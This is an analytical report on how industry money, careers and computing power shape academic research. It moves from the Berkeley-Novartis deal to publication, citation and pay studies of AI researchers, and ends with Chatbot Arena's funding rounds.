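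Some of Berkeley's faculty knew of a precedent. Sandoz, one of the companies that merged to form Novartis, had gained the right to review all inventions from the Scripps Research Institute in California and to license nearly half of them. Salon's *The $50 million question* (1998) reported that Sandoz had given up any right to control the scientists' activities, and that Berkeley's academic senate had made sure its members knew the history. This did little to calm the campus, because much of the anger was about how the Novartis deal was made. The faculty negotiators had signed confidentiality agreements. Kreeger's *University Bargains with Students' Rights* reports that nobody consulted the graduate students, although the company could review their work before publication. Many of the students said, however, that Novartis had not interfered or slowed them down.

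The dean of the department's college also arranged for the college to keep an unusually large share of the overhead payments. Rudy and Ten Eyck write that professors in other departments, who had played no part in negotiating the agreement, then feared their peers would think it had compromised them. This is close to Slaughter and Rhoades's description of managers who act outside the normal channels to bring in revenue and tie many other people's interests to it.

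The academic senate commissioned an external review from Michigan State University, where the sociologist Lawrence Busch led a team of ten. Their report came out in 2004, after the agreement had ended. According to Blumenstyk, Berkeley had sought patents on 20 of the department's inventions, ten of which came at least partly from company-funded work. The company, which had become Syngenta after Novartis spun off its agricultural business, expressed interest in six and licensed none. The department's research income had risen, but so had the income of another biology department at Berkeley and a plant-biology department at Michigan State, so the growth may have had little to do with the deal. Busch said that neither the worst fears nor the greatest hopes had come true.

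The reviewers still advised other universities against copying the agreement. They criticized Berkeley for weakening shared governance and thought the licensing rights were hard to reconcile with the proper stewardship of public money. But AANS Neurosurgeon's *Information Influence Innovation* quotes their judgment that the deal fitted the "emerging norms of university-based economic development," so the motives behind this unusual contract were common.

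Their most serious finding concerned Ignacio Chapela, an assistant professor who had opposed the agreement. In 2001 he and a student reported in *Nature* that genetically modified corn had contaminated Mexican crops. The report caused a furor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Biotech Deal Still Clouds Tenure*. Berkeley denied him tenure in 2003 but later reversed the decision. The reviewers took no position on whether he deserved tenure, but they had little doubt that the relationship with Novartis had been a factor and that it gave administrators a potential conflict of interest. If they were right, the agreement harmed one of its critics more than the scientists it funded.

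Rudy and Ten Eyck, who worked on the review, concluded that the deal had very little impact on the department or on biotechnology as a research area. This is good evidence against the fear that a sponsor would dictate results, but weaker evidence that the money had no influence on the choice of research questions. The department already specialized in the plant molecular biology that Novartis wanted, so the company had little reason to change the direction of the department's research. Robert Spear, who led the academic senate when the deal began, was disappointed that the reviewers had not looked more directly at whether it skewed research priorities.

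Syngenta let the agreement expire in November 2003, having reviewed some 375 research abstracts. *Syngenta ends plant-research deal with Berkeley* (Dalton, 2003) quotes a company scientist who explained that the firm was turning from discovery to getting products to market. Berkeley would have liked to renew, and its associate vice-chancellor for research said the money had paid for blue-sky work that would not otherwise have taken place. The agreement did benefit research, but the funding depended on a business strategy that changed after five years.

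### Secrecy and patenting in the life sciences

In 1997 the *Journal of the American Medical Association* published a survey by David Blumenthal and colleagues of 2,167 life scientists at American universities. About a fifth had delayed publishing results by more than six months at least once in the previous three years. Their reasons included to apply for patents, to protect a scientific lead and to slow the spread of unwelcome results. Delays were more common among researchers who had industry support or were commercializing their own work.

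This association does not prove that the companies caused the delays, because companies may prefer to fund scientists whose results are valuable and who would guard them anyway. In a later survey, published in the same journal in 2002, Eric Campbell and colleagues asked geneticists why they had refused requests for data or materials behind published papers. The most common answers were the effort involved and the need to protect their own or their junior colleagues' chances of publishing. Much scientific secrecy thus has an academic motive, one familiar to the Moon scientists Mitroff studied. *Contradiction, convergence and the knowledge economy* (Vallas and Kleinman, 2007) cites work by John Walsh and colleagues in which few scientists felt that patents constrained their work.

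In a 2009 paper, Pierre Azoulay, Waverly Ding and Toby Stuart followed the careers of nearly 3,900 academic life scientists to study the effects of patenting. Productive scientists are more likely to patent, so the economists weighted the data to allow for this. They still found that patenting raised the rate at which a scientist published without lowering the quality of the papers, which contradicts the idea that professors in this field stop publishing to make money. However, they also found signs that scientists who patented were moving toward questions of commercial interest.

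These results are compatible, since a scientist can publish more papers while holding some back for half a year and choosing more marketable subjects. For safety research, a delayed or missing paper may matter more than the total number published. *University Inc*, from the Open Society Foundations, summarizes an example from Berkeley given by Jennifer Washburn, a critic of commercialized universities. The biologist Tyrone Hayes found that a common herbicide caused deformities in frogs, and his sponsor, Syngenta, tried to delay publication. To publish promptly, Hayes had to find new funding and repeat the research. This is one critic's account of one case, but counting published papers would not have revealed the dispute.

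### Three rival accounts

Henry Etzkowitz and Loet Leydesdorff, the critics of Mode 2, proposed a more hopeful model, the triple helix. Universities, companies and the state each take on some of the others' work. For example, a university founds companies, a company trains researchers, and a government acts as an investor. The university gains influence because an economy based on knowledge needs what it produces. Applied to AI, the model predicts that companies will go on needing academic ideas and graduates, that universities can bargain for openness in return, and that governments can support them. *Towards Industrial Convergence* points out that this reasoning assumes mutual dependence, which weakens when companies control most of the means of discovery. It would be evidence against the model if AI companies could ignore universities' terms without loss.

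Vallas and Kleinman thought that universities and companies influenced each other, but not equally. In 2001 and 2002 they interviewed 95 people at six universities and 14 biotechnology firms around Boston and San Francisco. Universities were taking up entrepreneurial practices, while companies were adopting collegial habits such as the free exchange of ideas. They called this asymmetrical convergence because companies adopted academic norms to help them profit, often by attracting scientists and investors, whereas universities copied companies mainly to gain legitimacy and prestige. Contracts were only part of the cause, since scientists also took their habits with them when they changed jobs, and organizations imitated others they admired. The interviews were meant to help build a theory rather than to test one.

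If the theory is right, an AI company will let its researchers publish and attend conferences as long as that helps with hiring and reputation, and will restrict them when openness begins to help competitors or damage a product. University groups will come to value whatever companies reward. A company that kept publishing findings that hurt its business after it no longer needed to attract researchers would be evidence against the theory.

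Cecilia Rikap, an economist, expects a harsher outcome. In a post for Marxist Sociology that builds on a 2020 article with Hugo Harari-Kermadec, she argues that a few corporations have become intellectual monopolies. They concentrate knowledge, keep it secret or charge for it, and organize the research of other firms and universities around their own needs. She divides universities into three groups:

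- Teaching institutions compete for fee-paying students and train workers for the firms.
- Subordinate research universities do creative work but have little say in the priorities, and the monopolies collect most of the profit.
- Academic intellectual monopolies, such as Harvard, keep the economic gains from their own research.

Walter Powell and Jason Owen-Smith had already warned of a similar division in *Universities and the Market for Intellectual Property in the Life Sciences* (1998), which describes a winner-take-all contest between "have" and "have-not" universities. For AI, Rikap's argument implies that a few rich universities will work with the leading companies on tolerable terms, while the rest supply graduates and free ideas. Safety researchers at most universities would then study what the companies allowed. She gives less evidence of how the companies exert this control. She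 points out that Harvard's governing board includes people connected with large corporations, including Google. This shows that the companies have access to the university's leaders, but not that they choose its research.

### Where AI fits the theory badly

Slaughter and her co-authors developed the theory when the typical commercial discovery was a gene, a molecule or a plant. Such discoveries suit patents because a company with an exclusive license on a new drug can stop its rivals from selling the same compound. The university owned the patent that the company needed and could charge for its use. The Mercatus Center argues that university patents acted as a subsidy for the pharmaceutical industry's research.

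AI companies have less need for such licenses. *The US university-industry link in the R&D of AI* (Borsato and Llerena, 2024) reviews evidence that large private companies own most AI patents and that joint patents are uncommon, even though academics write most of the papers. A company can use an idea from a university's paper, and its advantage then comes from the computing power, data and staff it can apply to that idea. It may also keep its own methods secret rather than patent them, because a patent application has to explain how the invention works. The market behavior of universities, a major focus of the literature on academic capitalism, is therefore a poor guide to AI.

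Borsato and Llerena think universities are taking on a different role, training researchers in fundamental science whom companies then hire. They find this less alarming than many others do because it resembles the American system before the Second World War, when large firms also dominated innovation. But that system may also have been bad at letting outsiders check a company's safety claims, so the resemblance does not show whether outsiders can check such claims now.

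Market-like behavior fits AI much better. Professors still compete for grants, and now also need computing power and access to models, both of which companies can supply. Companies have a further advantage because they can hire researchers instead of licensing their work. The theory's account of dependence therefore still holds, but universities have less bargaining power than Berkeley had in 1998, when five firms wanted its plant biologists' expertise. Those biologists also got 73% of their sponsored research money from sources other than Novartis, and could have continued their research after a dispute with the company. A safety researcher who wants to test an unreleased model has to get access from the company that built it.

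## What publication records show about companies in AI research

Researchers can check parts of these theories against the published record. If universities and companies are growing alike, their papers should become more similar in subject, in how code is shared and in how they are published. If the thesis of asymmetrical convergence is right, academics should adapt more than companies do, and companies should gain more from it. Several recent studies have counted authors, topics, citations and acknowledgments in thousands of AI papers. They find that companies take part in a large minority of the published work, but they differ on how far this changes the research, partly because some of their measures are poor.

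### Joint papers and company money

The largest recent count, *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (Maganur and Kejriwal, 2026), covers 127,065 preprints posted between 2021 and 2025 in the AI category of arXiv, the field's main repository. The yearly total rose from 12,520 to 44,832. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, used the authors' affiliations to classify each paper as academic, company-only, mixed or unknown. It classified 93 of 100 hand-checked papers correctly.

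Of the 28,370 papers from 2025 that the model could classify, 65% had only academic authors, 26% had both academic and company authors, and 9% had only company authors. About three quarters of the papers with a company author therefore also had an academic one, so these mixed papers matter more to this question than the smaller number that companies write alone.

The records do not show clearly whether such partnerships are becoming more common. Among the papers that the model could classify, the mixed share fell from 30% in 2021 to 26% in 2025. But the model could not classify 37% of the papers from 2025. Maganur and Kejriwal examined 50 unclassified papers from each year by hand. If the other unclassified papers had the same make-up, the mixed share of all papers rose slightly, from about 26% to 28%. The direction of the trend thus depends on very small samples, such as the 50 papers from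 2025, of which 15 were mixed.

Maganur and Kejriwal also calculated a normalized collaboration index, which is the actual share of mixed papers (those with both academic and company authors) divided by the share expected if authors formed teams at random. The expected share depends on team size, because a large team is more likely to include someone from each side. If 80% of authors are academics and 20% work for companies, a random pair is mixed in 1 − 0.8² − 0.2² = 32% of cases, and a random team of five in 1 − 0.8⁵ − 0.2⁵, or about 67%. If only 27% of five-author papers are mixed, the index is 0.27 divided by 0.67, or about 0.4.

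In the real data, the index was well below 1 in every major subfield. Maganur and Kejriwal read too much into this when they conclude that a divide between universities and companies persists. Researchers mostly write with people they work beside, so the staff of two neighboring universities would also publish together much less often than if teams were formed at random. Showing that the boundary between universities and companies is unusually hard to cross would require the same index for other boundaries, such as those between universities or between countries.

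Companies can also fund papers that have no company author. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, looked for funders in the acknowledgments of 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences. They counted any funder that was neither public nor non-profit as a company, not only Big Tech. The share of papers with company funding rose from 0.6% in 1998 to 4% in 2016 and 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Between 2018 and 2022, companies funded about 10% of the papers, public bodies and non-profits funded 51%, and the rest named no funder.

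These are minimum figures, since authors sometimes forget to mention a funder, and a company may give computing time or access to a model instead of money. The database also had no usable records for NeurIPS, so Gnewuch and Ruas substituted another machine learning conference. They suspect that the fall after 2020 occurred partly because companies were moving to their own channels to publish research. Meta and OpenAI, for example, released their reports on LLaMA and GPT-4 without going through a conference. If they are right, companies were submitting less of their work to referees, but not necessarily doing or funding less research.

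### Variety of topics

In *Towards Industrial Convergence*, A. Houssard of the French research agency CNRS compared what academics and companies choose to study. The sample was about 9,250 papers from Papers with Code, a website that linked AI papers to their software. The papers covered three popular fields (computer vision, natural language processing and classifiers, which sort data into categories) and a declining one, expert systems. Academics wrote 79.5% of the papers, mixed teams 15.5% and companies alone 5.1%. Researchers at non-profits and government bodies counted as academics.

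Houssard measured the variety of topics with Shannon entropy, a quantity from information theory that expresses how uncertain we are about the topic of a randomly drawn paper. The formula is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of papers on topic i. The result is in bits because the logarithm is base 2.

A university group and a company group might work on the same four topics. If the university group gives each topic 25% of its papers, its entropy is 4 × 0.25 × 2 = 2 bits. If the company group gives one topic 70% and each of the others 10%, its entropy is about 0.36 + 3 × 0.33, or 1.36 bits. The company group has less variety, although a count of topics would show no difference. A group that wrote about only one topic would have an entropy of zero.

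A large group of papers will contain more rare topics simply because it is large, and the sample had almost four times as many academic papers as all other papers combined. Houssard therefore drew random samples the size of the smallest group and averaged the results of 1,000 draws. The academic papers were still more varied in all four fields.

Papers with at least one company author also relied more on conventional pairs of topics. Each paper carried three topic labels from OpenAlex, an open database of research publications. Houssard repeatedly shuffled the links in the data to find out how often each pair of topics would occur together by chance, and counted a pair as conventional if it actually occurred much more often than that. In their choice of topics, papers that companies wrote with others resembled those that companies wrote alone.

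Houssard cites two earlier papers, *A narrowing of AI research?* by Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos and a 2019 paper by Frank and colleagues, as evidence that AI research was concentrating on fewer tasks and methods, especially where companies took part. Gnewuch and Ruas found a much smaller difference between company-funded papers and others when they looked at the fields that papers cite. Company-funded papers directed 77% of their citations to ten fields, compared with 75% for publicly funded papers and 72% for unfunded ones.

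Most of the concentration on a few methods therefore appears regardless of who funds the research. Deep learning worked better than many rival methods, and researchers would probably have moved to it in large numbers without encouragement from companies. The higher figure for company papers is still a reason for concern, because researchers who all use the same few methods are likely to miss the same faults.

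### Software and formal publication

Houssard's sample included only academics and companies that had released code. Company teams more often supplied documentation, examples and images to help other people use it. Among 200 of the most popular projects, those with a company author had about 29 main contributors on average, and the purely academic ones about 17. Academic projects were more likely to use only Python (41% against 36%). Houssard infers that academics see code as a supplement to the paper, whereas companies see it as valuable in itself. However, academics maintained their software about as well as companies did, and responded slightly faster when users reported problems.

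The three groups also differed in how their papers reached print:

| Measure | Academic | Mixed | Company-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the sample | 79.5% | 15.5% | 5.1% |
| Share formally published | 23.2% | 14.3% | 4.7% |
| Average time from preprint to publication | 1.0 year | 1.2 years | 1.3 years |
| Inequality in the use of programming languages (Gini index) | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.64 |

Companies have the lowest Gini index, which means they spread their work over the widest range of languages. The index is 0 if a group uses all languages equally and 1 if it uses only one.

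The differences in publication time are less certain than those in the share published. Papers with a company author took an average of 1.17 years to be published and purely academic ones 0.97, a gap that would arise by chance about three times in a hundred. When Houssard split the papers into three groups, the difference was no longer statistically significant (p ≈ 0.09). The company-only average must also be based on only about 22 papers, the 4.7% of that group that were published.

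Houssard attributes the pattern to career pressures. Academics need publications to get jobs and grants, so they will accept a less prestigious journal. Company researchers can be more selective. Those in the sample published in fewer, more highly cited venues, so slow publication may be a sign of ambition.

These delays also differ from the ones that life scientists reported to David Blumenthal. Those scientists had kept their results from everybody, whereas Houssard measured the delay from when a preprint was already public. The delay, like the low rate of formal publication, has less to do with openness than with organized skepticism, because referees never judged most of the company papers.

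Even the academic figure of 23.2% looks low. Houssard describes the endpoint mostly as publication in a journal, but AI researchers often prefer to publish at conferences. If the database missed many conference versions, all three shares are too low, and the company share may be the most understated because companies have a strong presence at the major conferences.

### Citations and attention

Two years after release, papers by mixed teams of academic and company authors had more citations than those of the other groups. Mixed teams' software also did well on GitHub, a code-sharing site where users can star a project or make their own copy to modify. Purely academic papers got more citations than company-only papers, but company-only software got more stars and copies than academic software. Houssard also found that teams with a company author were more common among the papers and projects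 whose popularity was accelerating.

Gnewuch and Ruas found that company-funded papers were cited much more than others. Among papers from 2018 to 2022, the median number of citations was 86 for those funded by companies, 44 for those funded by public or non-profit bodies, and 10 for those that named no funder. By 2021, leading AI papers were citing company-funded work more often than expected from its share of all papers.

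Another of their results exaggerates the gap. They report that 12% of company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of publicly funded and 2% of unfunded ones. They calculated these percentages by dividing each group's h5-index by its number of papers. The h5-index is the largest number h such that h papers from the past five years have at least h citations each. For the 4,801 company-funded papers it was 570, which gives 12%. But when a group of papers doubles in size and its quality stays the same, its h5-index usually less than doubles, so this method favors small groups. The publicly funded group was more than five times as large as the company-funded one. The medians give a fairer comparison.

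Funding also explains little of why some papers are cited more than others. Gnewuch and Ruas report a correlation of 0.133 between funding type and citations, and write that funding accounts for 13.3% of the variation. But the share of variation is the square of the correlation, which is less than 2%.

A high citation count does not show that company money improved the research. Companies may choose to fund people who are already prominent. Companies also produce tools that their users cite, such as PyTorch, a software library from Meta.

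The full title of the paper also attributes "greater insularity" and a "larger recency bias" to company-funded work, but the evidence for both is slight. Company-funded papers cited other company-funded papers at a rate 2 percentage points above the average for the three funding groups. Publicly funded and unfunded papers cited their own groups at rates even further above average, so company-funded work was the least insular of the three on this measure. The average reference was 4.79 years old in a company-funded paper and 4.92 years old in a publicly funded one, a difference of about seven weeks. With so many papers, this difference is statistically reliable, but it is weak evidence that companies are making the field neglect older work.

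### Influence on academic co-authors

Houssard found no sign that academics who publish without companies had taken up company habits. Papers with both academic and company authors did resemble company papers, most strongly in their topics. Their rate of formal publication was almost exactly halfway between the rates for academic-only and company-only papers.

Houssard connects this with asymmetrical convergence. Academics in a mixed team gain resources and attention, and mixed papers are the most cited, but the academics give up some of their own ways of working. The company gets research on subjects it cares about and some of the legitimacy that comes with academic partners. The academics seem to adapt more than the company does.

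However, the same figures could appear even if no company had ever influenced an academic. A company that builds image-recognition software will look for professors who already study image recognition. If one of them writes a paper with the company's engineers, it will count as a mixed paper on a typical company topic, although the professor has not changed research topic. Other mixed papers may come from doctoral students on internships, who list their university as their affiliation even though the project was the company's from the start.

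Convergence is also a change over time, but Houssard compared groups of papers without following the people who wrote them. A better test would follow academics before and after their first paper with a company, and compare them with similar colleagues who never wrote one. Azoulay, Ding and Stuart did something like this for patenting in the life sciences. A similar study of AI researchers could show whether academics change topics after they start working with a company. It would still be hard to tell whether the company wanted the change or the academic sought out the company to make it.

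### AI companies that publish little

All of these studies start from papers, so they leave out companies that publish nothing. John Ioannidis, who studies research practices at Stanford University, started from a list of companies instead. In 2015 he had drawn attention to the lack of peer-reviewed research behind the blood-testing company Theranos, whose data later proved fraudulent. In July 2026 he and his colleagues posted a preprint on AI companies. 许 (2026) described it for the newspaper China Science Daily in *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* ("More than half of AI start-ups have never published a research paper").

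Ioannidis and his colleagues studied all 317 private AI companies worth more than $1 billion that existed between 1998 and 2025. They searched for journal articles, conference papers, reviews and preprints, and kept those with a company researcher as first or corresponding author. This rule excludes papers in which the company played only a supporting part. This left 2,077 publications, of which 1,389 were peer-reviewed and 688 were preprints.

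More than half of the companies had none. Together, the 317 companies accounted for about one in a thousand of the AI papers published in 2025. The top 5%, or about 16 companies, received over 90% of the citations, and OpenAI alone received nearly 40%. Even at OpenAI, which had about 4,500 employees, only eight people had published five or more papers that met the rule. Ioannidis finds it contradictory that companies said to be transforming science publish so little, and asks how anyone can tell whether their claims are true without publications.

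One answer is that companies publish elsewhere. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, told 许 that start-ups work much faster than journals and often present their research in blog posts and technical reports, which the preprint did not count. This omission is serious for a company whose main publications are system cards. Ghosh thinks where a company publishes matters less than whether it releases enough code, data or model weights for others to check the work. That is a better standard, but many companies would fail it too, because developers now withhold the training code for most notable models.

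The choice of companies also affects the result. The list contains only private companies, so it leaves out Google, Meta and Microsoft, which have some of the largest AI laboratories. It may include many firms that build products on other companies' models and have little research of their own to report. The figure of more than half therefore describes highly valued start-ups and is a poor guide to the few companies that build the most capable models.

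Nur Ahmed, whose work on the rise of industry in AI research appeared in *Science*, said that AI companies often gain little by disclosing an advance because they cannot rely on patents the way drug companies do. The AI ethicist Mohamed Abdalla gave the example of Google's 2017 paper on the architecture behind today's language models. Google patented parts of the technology, but nobody paid Google to use it.

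However, patents alone do not make an industry publish. Healthcare Dive reported on an earlier count of 425 papers from highly valued health-care start-ups, nearly half of them written by 23andMe and Adaptive Biotechnologies. Five of the start-ups that had already gone public or been acquired had published none. It may be normal for a few start-ups to produce most of the science, even where patents work well.

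Publishing more research would not always make AI safer. The computer scientist Emma Pierson has pointed out that AI research can speed up the development of dangerous models whether companies publish it or keep it secret. A company may therefore have a good reason to withhold some results, but a company that simply wants to hide them can give the same reason.

### Better documentation in conference papers

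The conference record offers the best evidence against a general decline in openness. Coakley and colleagues checked whether each experimental paper in their set of 56,800 supplied seven kinds of information that another team would need in order to repeat the work:

- the code;
- an open dataset;
- how the authors divided the data for training and testing;
- an outline of the algorithm;
- the computer hardware;
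- the versions of the software;
- the settings of the experiment.

The share of papers with at least five of the seven rose from 8% in 2014 to 43% in 2024, but only 1.7% had all seven. Four of the five conferences introduced checklists to encourage better reporting, and the fifth introduced a guideline, but Coakley and colleagues found no evidence that these sped up the improvement. Reporting was already improving, and the pace increased after the changes in only 15 of 35 comparisons. The main exception was information about hardware, which authors supplied much more often after NeurIPS began to ask for it.

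Purely academic papers were better documented between 2014 and 2017, but papers with at least one company author overtook them in 2018 and stayed ahead. Over the whole period the two groups were about equal. Company authors therefore did not hold back the improvement in documentation. This counts against the prediction, drawn from Ziman's account of proprietary research, that company researchers share less code and data than academics working on similar problems.

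The overtaking happened as the share of the conferences' papers with a company author was falling from its peak between 2018 and 2021. Coakley and colleagues suggest that the remaining company papers may be essentially academic work, written by people with academic backgrounds, and that the code for these papers may no longer give the company an advantage.

If companies stop publishing papers whose code they withhold, they could look more open without releasing anything more. Suppose a company publishes 100 papers a year and releases the code for 50 of them, then stops publishing 40 of the other 50. It now publishes 60 papers a year and still releases the code for 50. Its rate of sharing has risen from 50% to 83%, but outsiders have 40 fewer papers to read.

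This does not cancel the improvement among academics, who wrote most of the papers. But the measure is generous, because the language model that read the papers counted code as open if there was a link to it, without checking whether the link worked or the code was complete. Only rerunning the experiments can show whether the results can be reproduced.

### Unpublished work and motive

Publication counts do not show how many studies a company carried out and kept to itself. A laboratory that publishes 20 papers may have finished 22 projects or 200. In medicine, researchers register many clinical trials in advance, so others can later count the trials that never led to a paper. AI has no general register of this kind, so nobody outside a company can calculate what share of its findings it suppresses.

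Safety papers could also differ from the rest in ways the broad averages don't show. These studies classified papers by technical field, employer or funder, not by whether a result was good or bad for the company. A developer might share everything about its work on image recognition and nothing about a dangerous fault in its best-selling model. Its record would still look excellent, because most of its papers would cover subjects where it had nothing to hide.

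Motives are even harder to infer from publication records. A company-only paper may remain a preprint because managers wanted to avoid referees, because its authors had already moved to another project, or because nobody at the company needed a journal article to get promoted. Disinterestedness depends on who could have stopped or changed a paper, and an author list does not include the manager who approved it. Blumenthal and his colleagues had to ask life scientists why they delayed publication.

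## What pay, careers and company money show about universities

A researcher who joins a company and stops publishing disappears from the publication record. In *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) therefore tracked careers by linking a large database of academic papers to confidential US Census Bureau records of employers and pay. They followed about 42,000 AI researchers between 2001 and 2021.

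They counted a person as an AI researcher if the field that person had published in most was AI or a closely related one, such as computer vision or data science. They counted anyone whose main job was outside higher education as working in industry, so industry here includes hospitals and nonprofit laboratories. By this definition, industry employed 48% of AI researchers in 2001 and 68% in 2019. Its share of AI papers rose much less, from 27% to 32%.

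### The pay gap

In 2001 a researcher at the 99th percentile of pay in industry earned about $595,000 a year, twice the $301,000 earned at the same percentile in universities. By 2021 the industry figure was $1.94 million, about five times the university figure of $392,000. All four figures are in 2015 dollars. The gap between top earners in industry and universities grew by 400% in AI and by 75% among scientists in general. The true gap in AI is probably larger, because the records leave out unexercised share options.

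Most researchers never get offers of this size. Between 2011 and 2021, men in the sample earned an average of $158,000 in industry and $93,000 in universities, while women earned $113,000 and $77,000. Average academic pay in AI fell by 22% in real terms over the two decades. Akcigit and colleagues think the growing number of doctoral students and part-time teachers in the sample pulled the average down, so professors' pay did not necessarily fall by that much.

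### Who leaves, and when

The share of academic AI researchers who left for industry each year rose from 2.2% to 3.4% during the 2010s and early 2020s. Among those under 40, it rose from 4.4% in 2010 to 6.6% in 2021. At a constant 2021 rate, about half of a group of young academics would leave within ten years if nobody came back. Some do come back, but about 70% of those who left were still in industry five years later.

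In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. From that year on, young researchers moved more often to firms that had at least 1,000 employees and were more than 20 years old. Moves to other firms, including start-ups, stayed flat.

New AI PhDs had shifted toward industry earlier. The Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, in *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026) ("AI has sped up science and is also hollowing out universities"), cites figures from Stanford's AI Index. The share of new AI PhDs going into industry rose from 40.9% in 2011 to 70.7% in 2022, while the share going into universities fell from 41.6% to 20%. The widely quoted figure of 70% going into industry dates from 2020, so the share hardly changed over the next two years, and most of the shift came before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

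Established professors are now leaving for AI companies too. 张, in *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头* ("Top US professors leave in batches for OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI giants"), relays a list that The Information compiled in July 2026. It includes Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford and Bo Li of the University of Illinois, who went to Meta, and Maissam Barkeshli, who went to Anthropic. The Atlantic's rough count, which 爱范儿 also cites, found more than 80 current or former professors at four leading AI companies. The losses extend beyond computer science. Two professors at Stanford's business school are away this year, and their dean blames the companies' computing power, data and prospective share offerings, according to The News International's *Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI* (2026). These reports name people who left but give no total to compare them to, so they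 cannot show how fast the rate of departures is rising.

### Papers and patents after the move

People who change jobs may differ from people who stay put, so Akcigit and colleagues compared people who left a university for industry with people who moved from one university to another. They matched the two groups by age, field and year, and followed them from three years before the move to three years after. Before the move, the two groups had similar publishing trends.

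Three years after moving to industry, researchers were publishing roughly 65% fewer papers a year than expected from the comparison group (the estimated effect on log papers was −1.04, and e^−1.04 is about 0.35). Their pay was 63% higher by the same kind of comparison. They also had about 6.3 times as many patents (e^1.84).

Akcigit and colleagues interpret these results as a shift from open science to proprietary innovation. The patent figure looks large because academics obtain so few patents to begin with. The chance of publishing anything in a given year fell by 30 percentage points, while the chance of obtaining a patent rose by only six. Most of the people who stopped publishing therefore did not start patenting, and whatever they produced instead, perhaps a product, a secret method or a company report, does not appear in either record. This is worse for communalism than a switch to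 patents would be, because a patent at least describes the invention.

Azoulay, Ding and Stuart had found that life scientists who patented went on to publish more. The two results are consistent if commercial activity does little harm to scientists' publishing while they keep a university job, but changing employers does much more harm.

The company also gains authority over what the researcher works on. 爱范儿 relays a Financial Times report on the team behind AlphaFold, the protein-structure system that won Hassabis and Jumper their Nobel Prize. Within a year, Google had reassigned most of the original authors, and nearly a quarter of the full-time core authors had left the company. Google moved Jumper to an AI coding team for a time. Pushmeet Kohli, who runs the company's AI work for science, replied that his teams had widened their scope without changing direction. Still, no university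 could have moved a Nobel laureate to a different subject, and Jumper responded by joining another company, Anthropic.

### Computing power as a form of dependence

Academics working alone built about 65% of large machine-learning models in the early 2010s but less than 10% in the 2020s, according to 爱范儿. Higher salaries would not reverse this. Anca Dragan, a Berkeley professor, said she joined Google DeepMind because she needed the data, computing power and budget that frontier safety research requires. At a university, a researcher might have to win a grant, buy equipment, hire engineers and then wait for a turn on the machines. Parekh's newsletter *AI: The Commercial vs Academia war for AI Researchers* quotes a press account of graduate students who "scrounge" for the chips they need.

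How much this matters depends on the question a researcher wants to answer:

| What the researcher has | What it allows | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Published company reports | Checking the reasoning and comparing companies' claims | Any test of the claims |
| A model with downloadable weights, and chips to run it | Studying the model's internal computations, retraining it, removing its safeguards | The leading closed models |
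| Paid or donated access through an interface | Testing how a released model behaves, including under attack | The model's internals, and any repeat of the test once the company withdraws the model |
| An agreement with the developer | Testing a model before release or without its safeguards | Whatever the agreement excludes |

Much safety research needs only what the second row lists. A method for detecting deception that works on several open models may well work on closed ones. But nobody can show that a particular closed model is safe by studying an open one, and the closed models are the ones companies are selling to the public. To check a company's claim that its closed model is safe, an academic needs that company's consent.

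Even open academic work often runs on company hardware. Before Koyejo left Stanford, a doctoral student in the group developed Marin 32B, a well-regarded open model. The Marin project trained its models on chips that Google lends to researchers through its TPU Research Cloud program, so it depended on Google whether or not Google influenced it.

### What companies and universities agree to

In March 2025, OpenAI started the NextGenAI consortium with 15 institutions, including Harvard, MIT, Oxford and the California State University system. It committed $50 million in research grants, computing funds and access to its models. Part of this support is in credits that researchers can spend only on OpenAI's products, so studies that rely on them will examine or use OpenAI's models. The credits also cost OpenAI less than their face value.

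Professors on joint appointments or leave also do research, but often for the company rather than the university. Fei-Fei Li took leave from Stanford to lead AI at Google Cloud, and Yann LeCun gave up full-time academic work at New York University to direct Meta's AI laboratory. Rahul Jain of the University of Southern California went to Google DeepMind on sabbatical in March 2026. Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told The Information that professors might learn things in industry that they could not learn at a university and bring them back to their students, but he doubts this will happen. He expects most of his colleagues on leave to stay in industry, because it is hard to give up its resources and go back to working with poorly equipped graduate students.

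Others stay at the university and take a second job. The share of academic AI researchers with more than one payroll job rose from 9.9% in 2001–2016 to 11.5% in 2017–2021, and the share of their income from second jobs rose from 6.3% to 7.6%. Neither figure rose among scientists in general. The Census records omit most consulting fees, so the true figures are higher, perhaps much higher.

A campus-wide purchase differs from the other deals because it makes the university a customer, with no research attached. In February 2025 California State University agreed to buy ChatGPT for more than 460,000 students and 63,000 staff, at a cost of about $17 million for 18 months, or roughly $32 per person. Such a deal is a weaker sign of corporate capture than the others, since the money flows from the university to the company and a large buyer can threaten to go elsewhere. The greater concern is that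 the same university may also be the company's partner. California State joined NextGenAI a month later, and an administrator negotiating a discount with a company may not welcome a professor's hostile report on its product.

### Chatbot Arena

Researchers and students at Berkeley started Chatbot Arena in 2023 to compare AI models. A user types a question, two anonymous models answer, and the user votes for the better answer. The site ranks the models by these votes, and its ranking became the most influential in the field. In 2025 the group spun the site out as a company, LMArena, now called Arena.

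| Date | Money raised | Valuation | Lead investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | $100 million | $600 million | Andreessen Horowitz and UC Investments |
| January 2026 | $150 million | $1.7 billion | Felicis and UC Investments |
| October 2026 | $200 million | $3.1 billion | Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures |

The figures come from Bloomberg Law's *Group Behind Chatbot Arena Raises Funds for $600 Million Startup* (2025), SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026) and HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). UC Investments manages the University of California's money, so the university co-led the first two rounds of investment in a company that grew out of one of its own research projects.

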